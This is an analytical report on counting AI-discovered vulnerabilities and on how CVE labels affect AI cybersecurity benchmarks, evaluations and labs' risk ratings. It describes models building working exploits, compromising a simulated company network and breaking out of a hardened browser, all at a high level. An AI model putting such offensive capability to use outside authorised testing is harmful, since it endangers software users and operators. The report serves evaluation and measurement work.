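Mozilla announced on 21 April 2026 that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview. It published the security advisory the same day, which listed 41 CVE IDs and credited Claude by name for three of them.

flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026), a post on a security blog, argues that the announcement had inflated the total. The writer compared it with Firefox 148 in February, when Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had announced 22 vulnerabilities that time, and its advisory credited Anthropic with exactly 22 CVEs. That was about five reports for each CVE, whereas 271 bugs and three CVEs would be 90 to one. The writer considered whether the rest might be in Mozilla's rollup CVEs but rejected the idea, because the rollups credited Mozilla's own staff and didn't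 mention Anthropic.

Mozilla confirmed in May that it had included the bugs in the rollups. Its own staff had found the 271 bugs by running the model, so it treated them as internal discoveries. Firefox 150 had three rollup CVEs, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total, 316, is higher than 271 because the rollups also include bugs that staff found with other models, with automated testing or by hand.

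The three CVEs that credit Anthropic by name cover different bugs, which Anthropic's researchers had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla gave each one its own CVE ID, as it does for any outside report. The ratio of 90 to one therefore compares two groups of bugs that don't overlap.

Depending on the rule, the same release gives these totals:

| What to count in Firefox 150 | Total |
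|---|---|
| Bugs in the rollups plus one for each other CVE ID | 354 |
| Bugs in the three rollups | 316 |
| Bugs found with Mythos Preview | 271 |
| Bugs found with Mythos Preview and rated sec-high | 180 |
| CVE IDs in the advisory | 41 |
| Rollup CVEs | 3 |
| CVEs that credit Anthropic by name | 3 |

Mozilla's explanation accounts for the 268 vulnerabilities said to be missing from the record. But the blogger was right that February's count of 22 and April's count of 271 measure different things. Anthropic still compared them in May, writing that Mozilla had found "over ten times more" vulnerabilities than it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

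The ratio is 12 to one using February's 22 CVEs, but only 2.4 to one using all 112 reports. A fair figure is probably somewhere in between, depending on how many of the other 90 reports described security bugs that were new to Mozilla. Mozilla had also built its own system for running the models in the meantime, so the new model wasn't the only change.

Readers can also disagree about whether all 271 were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 180 of them sec-high, 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low, without requiring a working exploit. A commenter on the blog post complained that security professionals expect a vulnerability to have a published CVE. By that rule, the staff's 316 findings would count as three vulnerabilities, so counting CVEs can't be a useful measure of how much they found.

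AI found more than those 271 bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. Besides the 271, its staff found another 111 and outsiders reported 41. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview and another third from other AI models. In total, AI found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%, not counting any that outsiders found with AI.

### VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs

Since April, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has kept a separate list of CVEs that he can trace to Anthropic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, the list had 442 entries. That was about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to that point.

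The dashboard shows only 230 CVE records for a similar period. The main reason is probably that Anthropic counts only CVE IDs for findings in its ledger. Garrity also searches CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux kernel changes for credits to Anthropic, and reads advisories by hand to catch others, so he can include flaws that the company's researchers reported outside the ledger.

The ledger has also omitted existing CVE IDs. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that only 14 of the findings shown there had a CVE ID listed, although all of them had one. The dashboard counts 230 IDs, but fewer than 100 of them appear on the page, because Anthropic lists an ID only after the waiting period has ended and the CVE record is public. So neither total is simply a part of the other.

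The choice of rule mattered even more when there were fewer CVEs to count. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 credited the company's researchers, ten came from work with outside partners, and one named Project Glasswing. A journalist could have reported either 75 or one as the project's total.

Rollups, which group several bugs under one CVE ID, also lower Garrity's total of 442. If Mozilla had given each of the 271 Firefox bugs its own CVE ID, as the CVE Program's rules recommend for flaws that developers can fix independently, and had credited Anthropic's model in each record, the total would have been 713.

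The 0.5% is therefore a minimum for Anthropic's models, not an estimate of AI's share of all CVEs. It leaves out flaws that companies find by using Claude on their own code without crediting it, and any found with other companies' models. Garrity's colleague Josh Bressers thinks AI searches account for most of this year's rise, which is compatible with the 0.5% figure.

Several of the post's criticisms rest on mismatched figures. Garrity compares his 442 CVEs with 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, and concludes that he has tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic has disclosed. The dashboard's closest equivalent to his 442 CVEs is its count of 230 CVE records. He also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which maintainers had never seen. He describes all 7,349 ledger entries as public, although the affected project and the type of flaw are still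 hidden in many of them.

Garrity also finds the true-positive rate hard to believe, since it rose while the number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from two to 1,670. He attributes the duplicates to delay, because the longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw. But in the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, and "withdrawn" for one that matches an issue others already knew about. Duplicates also can't lower the true-positive rate, because Anthropic counts them as real.

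Other criticisms are stronger. The ledger showed only 217 fixes when the dashboard showed 629, and the gap has grown since September, when the figures were 202 and 421. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard, but outsiders can't check most of the 629 patches until the ledger lists them. Garrity also found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which supports his general point about delay.

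The post cites the fact that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws as evidence against Anthropic's warnings, but two is too few to show much. The expected number would be about six at the 1.4% exploitation rate that VulnCheck gives for vulnerabilities in general, and one at the rate that Google's researchers found for flaws disclosed in 2026.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advice on which flaws to fix first, so it stands to gain if customers believe that raw totals are misleading and that few flaws matter. Its September post ends with an invitation to try its products. Garrity does publish the full list of CVEs, so anyone can check the 442, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can check the 37,966.

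### Totals from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, gives a much narrower total. In one run, the company's AI agents found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, about $1,280 per flaw. The agents built a working attack for each flaw, according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026).

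Comparing 948 with Anthropic's 37,966 candidates makes little sense, because the candidates include crashes and guesses that nobody has checked. A working attack is better evidence of a vulnerability than a crash, and an attack that takes over the machine breaks one of the kernel's main guarantees. Under the kernel's threat model, it is hard to call a flaw that allows this an ordinary bug unless the attack needs unusual settings.

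OpenAI's agents also wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched" only after the maintainers have released a fix. The number of CVE IDs may also differ, because the kernel's CVE team assigns them by fix rather than by flaw.

Google's latest research, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), covers flaws from any source and gives no comparable total for Google's own tools. Google's figure of about 20 flaws found by Big Sleep dates from August 2025, before the present surge. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers think this largely reflects where people point their AI agents, which is often at software that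 protects something important.

Google's researchers also explain why any count of AI-found CVEs will be too low. CVE records have no standard tag for AI, so researchers have to identify AI-found flaws from credits and descriptions. Cloud companies also often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE ID, whether or not AI found them.

Epoch AI (2026) avoids relying on credits to AI by measuring how the number of CVEs changed over time. It counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux kernel project, to leave out less reliable submissions. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview was announced. This method can include flaws that AI found but wasn't credited for. Epoch AI acknowledges that it also includes flaws people found without AI because the publicity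 made them look harder. Attributing the whole increase to AI would therefore probably overstate its contribution, though CVE credits may understate it.

### Questions to ask of any total

In October 2026, *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, BriefTea's short summary of a Reuters report, reported that Project Glasswing found more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. In September, Anthropic's dashboard still listed only 26,153 candidates. The difference probably comes from the project's partners, companies that use the model on their own software. The following questions would help a reader interpret the 100,000 figure and apply equally to smaller totals.

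- What does each item stand for? It could be a suspicion, a crash, a bug, a fix, an advisory or a CVE ID. Cloudflare, one of the partners, had found 2,000 bugs by May but rated only 400 of them high or critical, so it could have contributed either number.
- Who checked the items, and against what standard? A partner that scans its own code both finds the flaws and judges them. It knows the software well, but outsiders can't see its threat model or its mistakes.
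- Which items did the reviewers check? If they started with the most promising ones, their success rate doesn't apply to the rest.
- Has anyone removed the duplicates? Large companies use many of the same open-source libraries, so several partners may have found the same flaw. Adding their totals together would count it several times.
- Who rated the severity, and when? A model's first rating may change once the maintainer explains how people use the software.
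- Which date decides whether an item belongs in the period? A flaw found in June may not get a public CVE record until the autumn, so a count by discovery date will run ahead of a count by publication date.
- If there is an earlier total to compare it with, did the counting rule stay the same? A tenfold increase could come from a better model, a larger search or a change from CVE IDs to bugs.
- What would the method miss? A count that relies on credits leaves out companies that don't mention AI, and a count of CVE IDs leaves out flaws that a company fixed quietly in its own service.
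- Can anyone outside the organization check a sample? A company may have good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could still give an independent reviewer 200 findings chosen at random and publish the verdicts.

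## Using vulnerability labels to measure what an AI can do

Evaluations of AI models use vulnerability labels in two ways. Researchers can collect flaws that developers have already fixed and test how many of them a model finds or reproduces. Or a company can have its model search current software, then cite the findings that maintainers accept. Either way, the score depends partly on the people who decided which flaws count, because their decisions supply the ground truth, the answers that an evaluator treats as correct.

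### CyberGym and its 1,507 fixed bugs

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took the tasks in *CyberGym* from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that constantly feeds random input to open-source programs and records what crashes them. For each crash that developers had fixed, the researchers found the code change that stopped it, which gave them one version of the program with the flaw and one without. An AI model then rewrote the developers' note about the change as a short description of the flaw. After removing vague, duplicate and unrepeatable cases, the researchers had 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, including curl and FFmpeg.

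In the main test, a model gets the description and the faulty version of a program, and has to write an input that crashes it. The input must trigger a sanitizer, a tool like the one Mozilla uses to detect memory errors, in the faulty version but not in the fixed one. A computer can check this, so nobody has to judge the answers.

In 2025 the best models succeeded on about 20% of CyberGym's tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, omits CyberGym because it is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the leading models.

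The highest score an AI can realistically achieve is below 100%. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. depthfirst's researchers also found tasks in which the description, the patch and the expected answer didn't match. They conclude that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mean little.

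Wang and colleagues call all 1,507 flaws in CyberGym vulnerabilities, but they chose each one because a sanitizer detected a crash and a developer fixed it. No CNA or maintainer had to decide that the crash mattered for security. The tasks include null-pointer crashes, which curl's maintainers usually class as ordinary bugs, and many crashes in GNU Binutils, most of which would probably fall outside that project's current security policy. CyberGym is still a fair way to compare models, since they all face the same tasks. But a score of 90% doesn't mean a model can reproduce 90% of what maintainers would call vulnerabilities.

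The test can also mark a useful discovery as a failure. In the 2025 evaluation, the models wrote 759 inputs that also crashed the fixed versions, which meant that either the input had triggered a different flaw or the fix was incomplete. Thirty-five of those inputs still crashed the newest versions, and the researchers identified nine previously unreported flaws from them.

The researchers also let two models search 431 projects without any descriptions. In total, they confirmed 34 previously unknown flaws. By the time they wrote the paper, developers had patched ten, and four had CVE IDs. The same work could therefore be counted as 34, ten or four flaws, and the two smaller counts depend partly on how quickly other people acted.

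Finding a flaw without a description is much harder than reproducing one from a description. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, found flaws without a description in only 3.5% of the CyberGym tasks. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was already saturated. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), released the same month, is meant to fill part of that gap with 920 tasks in which a model must find a flaw, prove it and write a patch.

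### Benchmarks built from known CVEs

CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known, exploitable vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, a model succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading files it shouldn't have access to or gaining extra privileges. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 applications and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. The CVE label determines which applications get into the test, but the model has to cause actual harm to pass. The main weakness is the test's small size, because with 40 tasks, two lucky successes raise the score by five percentage points. BountyBench, a similar benchmark, also has 40 tasks.

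ExploitBench shows how quickly public CVEs can stop being a useful test. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit on a 16-step scale that ends with running an attacker's code. Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the last step in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI didn't fully trust that score, because the model might have learned about the flaws from public text during its training. It therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. A table by the security company NeuralTrust gives the results:

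| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

The drop shows that a perfect score on old CVEs is weak evidence of how a model will do on new ones. It doesn't measure memorization, because the newer flaws may be harder and the two scores may not measure exactly the same thing. During the second test, Astra also found and used two V8 flaws that weren't in the answer key.

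Some benchmarks contain tasks that nobody can complete. In ExploitGym, models must turn each of 869 known flaws into unauthorized code execution. Its designers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow this in the default setup, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the highest possible score. By that estimate, a model that scores 60% has solved almost all the solvable tasks, but a reader who didn't know about the limit would think it had failed at two-fifths of them.

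### Label errors in older datasets

Before 2025, many researchers tested whether a model could read a single function, a small named part of a program, and tell whether it was vulnerable. They needed thousands of labelled functions, and few of those labels came from security experts. *DiverseVul* (2023) describes the usual shortcut of labelling every function altered by a vulnerability fix as vulnerable. If the developer of the thumbnail program fixed the miscalculated picture size and tidied up four other functions in the same change, the dataset would label all five functions vulnerable, though only one was.

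*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) measured how often such labels were right by having people check 50 functions labelled as vulnerable from each dataset. The labels were correct for 24% of the functions in Devign, 36% in VulnPatchPairs, which derives from Devign, and 94% in SVEN. With only 50 functions, the Devign figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way, but it would still be poor. All three datasets relied on manual labelling, so manual labelling doesn't guarantee good labels.

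An earlier study put the accuracy of Devign's labels at 80%. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) explains that this figure covered all the functions, including those labelled secure, and that "secure" labels are more likely to be right. Most functions have no flaws, so even a careless labeller will usually be right to call one secure.

Bad labels can make a model look better than it is. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) compared models' results on the original labels with their results on corrected ones. With the corrected labels, precision, the share of a model's "vulnerable" verdicts that are right, fell by 29% on the Devign dataset, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A. The models had learned the mistakes in the original labels, and repeating those mistakes counted as correct when they were scored against the same labels.

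Recall, the share of vulnerable functions that a model finds, didn't change significantly. But the researchers had only removed wrong "vulnerable" labels. They hadn't looked for vulnerable functions that were missing the label, and there are probably many. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), a review of earlier research, cites a study in which researchers could trace a fix for only 75% of vulnerability reports. A dataset built from fixes leaves out the other 25%.

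CyberGym avoids most of these errors by running the program instead of relying on a function's label. Its remaining problem is that some descriptions are vague, which matters much more now that models score over 90% than it did when they scored 20%.

### An invented example with 100 reported flaws

In a made-up example, an AI reports 100 flaws in a program. Of these, 40 match known CVEs, 30 are real but have no CVE, and 30 are wrong. An evaluator who counts only known CVEs as correct will measure a precision of 40%, although 70% of the reported flaws are real. The evaluator can't tell from the CVE list which of the other 60 reports are real.

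The evaluator could ask the program's maintainers to judge the 60 findings that don't match a CVE. That would separate discoveries from mistakes, but the result would depend on the maintainers' standard. Suppose they would accept 20 of the 30 unlabelled flaws as vulnerabilities this year. Next year, after receiving many minor reports, they adopt a stricter standard and would accept only five of the same 30. The model's measured precision would drop from 60% to 45%, even though the model and its findings are the same.

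A better model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose a newer model also reports 100 flaws but makes far fewer mistakes, and maintainers accept the same proportion of its unlabelled flaws under each standard.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a known CVE | 40 | 40 |
| Real but unlabelled | 30 | 48 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Share that are real | 70% | 88% |
| Share accepted, old standard | 60% | 72% |
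| Share accepted, stricter standard | 45% | 48% |

If the evaluator tested the older model under the old standard and the newer one under the stricter standard, the score would fall from 60% to 48%, even though a comparison within any row shows that the newer model is better. The stricter standard also hides progress, because the models differ by 18 percentage points in the share of real flaws but by only three under that standard. curl's maintainers have already adopted a stricter standard, and their figures of 11% and 91% for one batch show that such gaps occur in practice.

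### Well-audited and neglected code

The choice of project can change a score even more than the choice of standard. Suppose a model scans two projects of the same size and makes 20 wrong reports about each. Researchers have searched the first project for years, and the model finds the four real flaws that are left. Nobody has searched the second, and the model finds 80 real flaws in it. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 17% on the first project and 80% on the second.

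A company that wants impressive results could therefore choose neglected code, and a sceptic could point to a project like curl. Epoch AI suggests that curl may be one of the hardest known tests of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, because several AI tools had already scanned it. The May scan found a single low-severity vulnerability, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that earlier AI models were already very good at finding flaws. The result is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview would find in code that nobody had scanned.

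CVE counts can also rise because more money is spent on searching, even if the models haven't improved. The rise in CVEs that Epoch AI measured at 21 large organizations came soon after some of them gained access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for its program. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on searches. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending, an evaluator would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

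### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026, Echo, the software supply chain company that had questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, ran three models on the same code from three open-source projects. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They produced 446 findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo cut these to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false positives, and findings about documented behaviour or code that an attacker can't reach.

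Only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results. Another 20 appeared in two models' results, and the other 100 appeared in just one. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which reprints Echo's press release, all three models had flagged eight issues before the filtering, which removed seven of them. This small sample suggests that agreement among models can't replace a review.

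The models also disagreed about severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in a widely used JavaScript package critical and Mythos rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not count it as a vulnerability because the documentation already described the behaviour. Echo rated it low after its own testing. Overall, the models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and automated tests confirmed 31 of those at high severity.

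Echo concludes that an attacker using one model may find flaws that a defender using another will miss. Its results fit a simpler explanation equally well: the models may not have different blind spots, and each may just find a small and partly random share of the flaws. Suppose the code contained 290 such issues and each model independently found one in six. On average, about 101 issues would turn up in only one model's results, 20 in two and one in all three, which is almost exactly what Echo got. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so 290 isn't a serious estimate of the total.

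CyberGym's 2025 results are similar. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4.1, inside four different agent programs, which control how a model uses its tools. Together the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one solved alone. So overlap can be low even when the model is the same. Running each of Echo's three models several times would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model.

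Echo sells a service that runs several models over a customer's code, so it benefits from the conclusion that one model isn't enough. It hasn't named the three projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't check the results yet. Other research broadly agrees. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) covers a similar result from Contrast Security, another vendor. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes an academic comparison of 11 models, none of which was reliably best across Android, connected-device and blockchain code.

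Low overlap is a problem for anyone who builds an answer key from one model's discoveries. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", describes a benchmark of nine bugs that Mythos had found. Another Anthropic model did most of the checking. This is an easy way to get recent, confirmed bugs, and it can show whether other models find what Mythos found, but not whether they are worse at finding bugs in general, because the key leaves out real bugs that Mythos missed. Scoring Echo's three models against the findings of just one would have counted most of what the other two found as wrong.

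### Other tests of success

An evaluator can avoid asking anyone for a label by testing for something a computer can detect, such as a reproducible crash. But a crash doesn't show whether the flaw crosses a security boundary, and many serious flaws, such as a function that accepts wrong passwords, never cause a crash. Crashes also no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Anthropic runs its models on about 830 starting points in open-source software and grades the worst outcome each model can produce.

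| Model | Trials with at least a crash | Number that reached the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The top grade means the model could take control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1 ranks last by number of crashes but first by number of top grades.

A stricter test is whether a model can breach a boundary stated in advance, for instance by retrieving a secret it has no permission to read. This shows differences between models that a count of flaws misses. Anthropic had two models try to exploit flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

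*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, applies the idea to real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones, 39% on the hard ones and 0% on the hardest, "elite" ones. Difficulty ratings are human judgments too, and here the model did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones.

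A test like this misses dangerous flaws that the model failed to exploit in the time allowed. The result also depends on the setup, since an exploit may work only because the evaluator switched off certain protections. Somebody still has to choose which boundary the model must breach. If a model broke into the Linux kernel using a crafted disk image, most desktop users would say it had breached a boundary, but it would not have done so under the kernel's threat model.

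An accepted patch shows that someone who knows the code thought it was worth changing. But maintainers also accept patches for ordinary bugs, and a good patch can wait months because nobody has time to read it. Acceptance also doesn't prove that a patch works. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases in CyberGym in which the developers' original fixes were incomplete. *CyberGym-E2E* checks patches automatically, which requires tests of whether the program still works normally, and it describes preparing enough of those tests as "a significant challenge".

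The last alternative is to test whether a model can complete a whole attack on a simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. The institute's staff planted no way in. Both models compromised the network in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

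This test comes closest to measuring what a company fears, because the weakness that let the model in doesn't need to have a CVE ID or qualify for one. But the result covers one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion. A pass also doesn't show how many flaws the model could have found, so a maintainer who wants to know what to expect from AI reports would learn more from a test of how well the model finds flaws.

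### Do laboratories' risk ratings depend on CVE counts?

AI companies rate how dangerous their models are and use the ratings to decide which safeguards each model needs. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating is "Critical", and its criteria don't mention CVEs. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

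In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and in September it concluded that Astra had. It cited the benchmark scores and tests by experts in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. It did not cite the number of CVE IDs assigned to Astra's discoveries as evidence.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 relies on the same sort of evidence. All four of the capability tests it reports look at crashes or working exploits, and Anthropic writes that the results were strong enough to justify extra safeguards. Turning test results into a rating still takes judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's decisions about its formal risk categories are "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. The examples there concern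 biology and AI research, not cybersecurity, but applying OpenAI's conditions also requires someone to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "hardened".

The formal ratings don't depend on CVE counts, but vulnerability labels influence them indirectly. OpenAI chose its 20 newer flaws partly for their high severity ratings, and ExploitGym takes some of its tasks from CVE records. A vendor that rates memory errors by their symptoms, as Mozilla does, will supply more "high-severity" tasks than one that waits for proof of an exploit.

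Critics therefore can't refute a risk rating by showing that few of a model's findings received CVE IDs, and a company can't support one with a long list of CVEs unless it shows that the model could exploit the flaws. CVE counts have more influence in announcements and press coverage, where they are easy to quote and hard to check.

### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a result based on vulnerability labels should give readers enough information to recalculate it under a different rule. The table continues the invented example with the older model and the stricter standard, but adds 20 more reports from that model that nobody has judged.

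| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the model searched | Version 2.1 of one program, which two other AI tools had already scanned |
| Who judged the findings | Two of the program's maintainers, who knew that an AI had reported them |
| Which policy they used, and which version | The project's security policy as of 1 November 2026 |
| How many findings nobody judged | 20 of 120; the maintainers took the reports in the order they arrived |
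| Result under a strict definition | 45 findings accepted as vulnerabilities |
| Result under a broad definition | 70 findings confirmed as real defects |

The 20 unjudged findings limit what anyone can conclude. The strict result is 45% of the 100 judged findings, but across all 120 it could be anywhere from 38%, if the maintainers would reject the other 20, to 54%, if they would accept them all. The broad result is 70% of the judged findings and between 58% and 75% of all 120. If the maintainers had started with the most promising reports, the true figures would probably be toward the lower end of each range.

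The version of the policy matters most when somebody compares two models. If the maintainers changed their policy between the tests, the evaluator should ask them to judge a random sample of the older model's findings again under the new version. These should be mixed with the newer model's findings and shown without the earlier verdicts. For a project like curl, where checking one report can take hours, rechecking 30 old findings might take somebody a week. An AI company that wants to cite the comparison should pay for that work.
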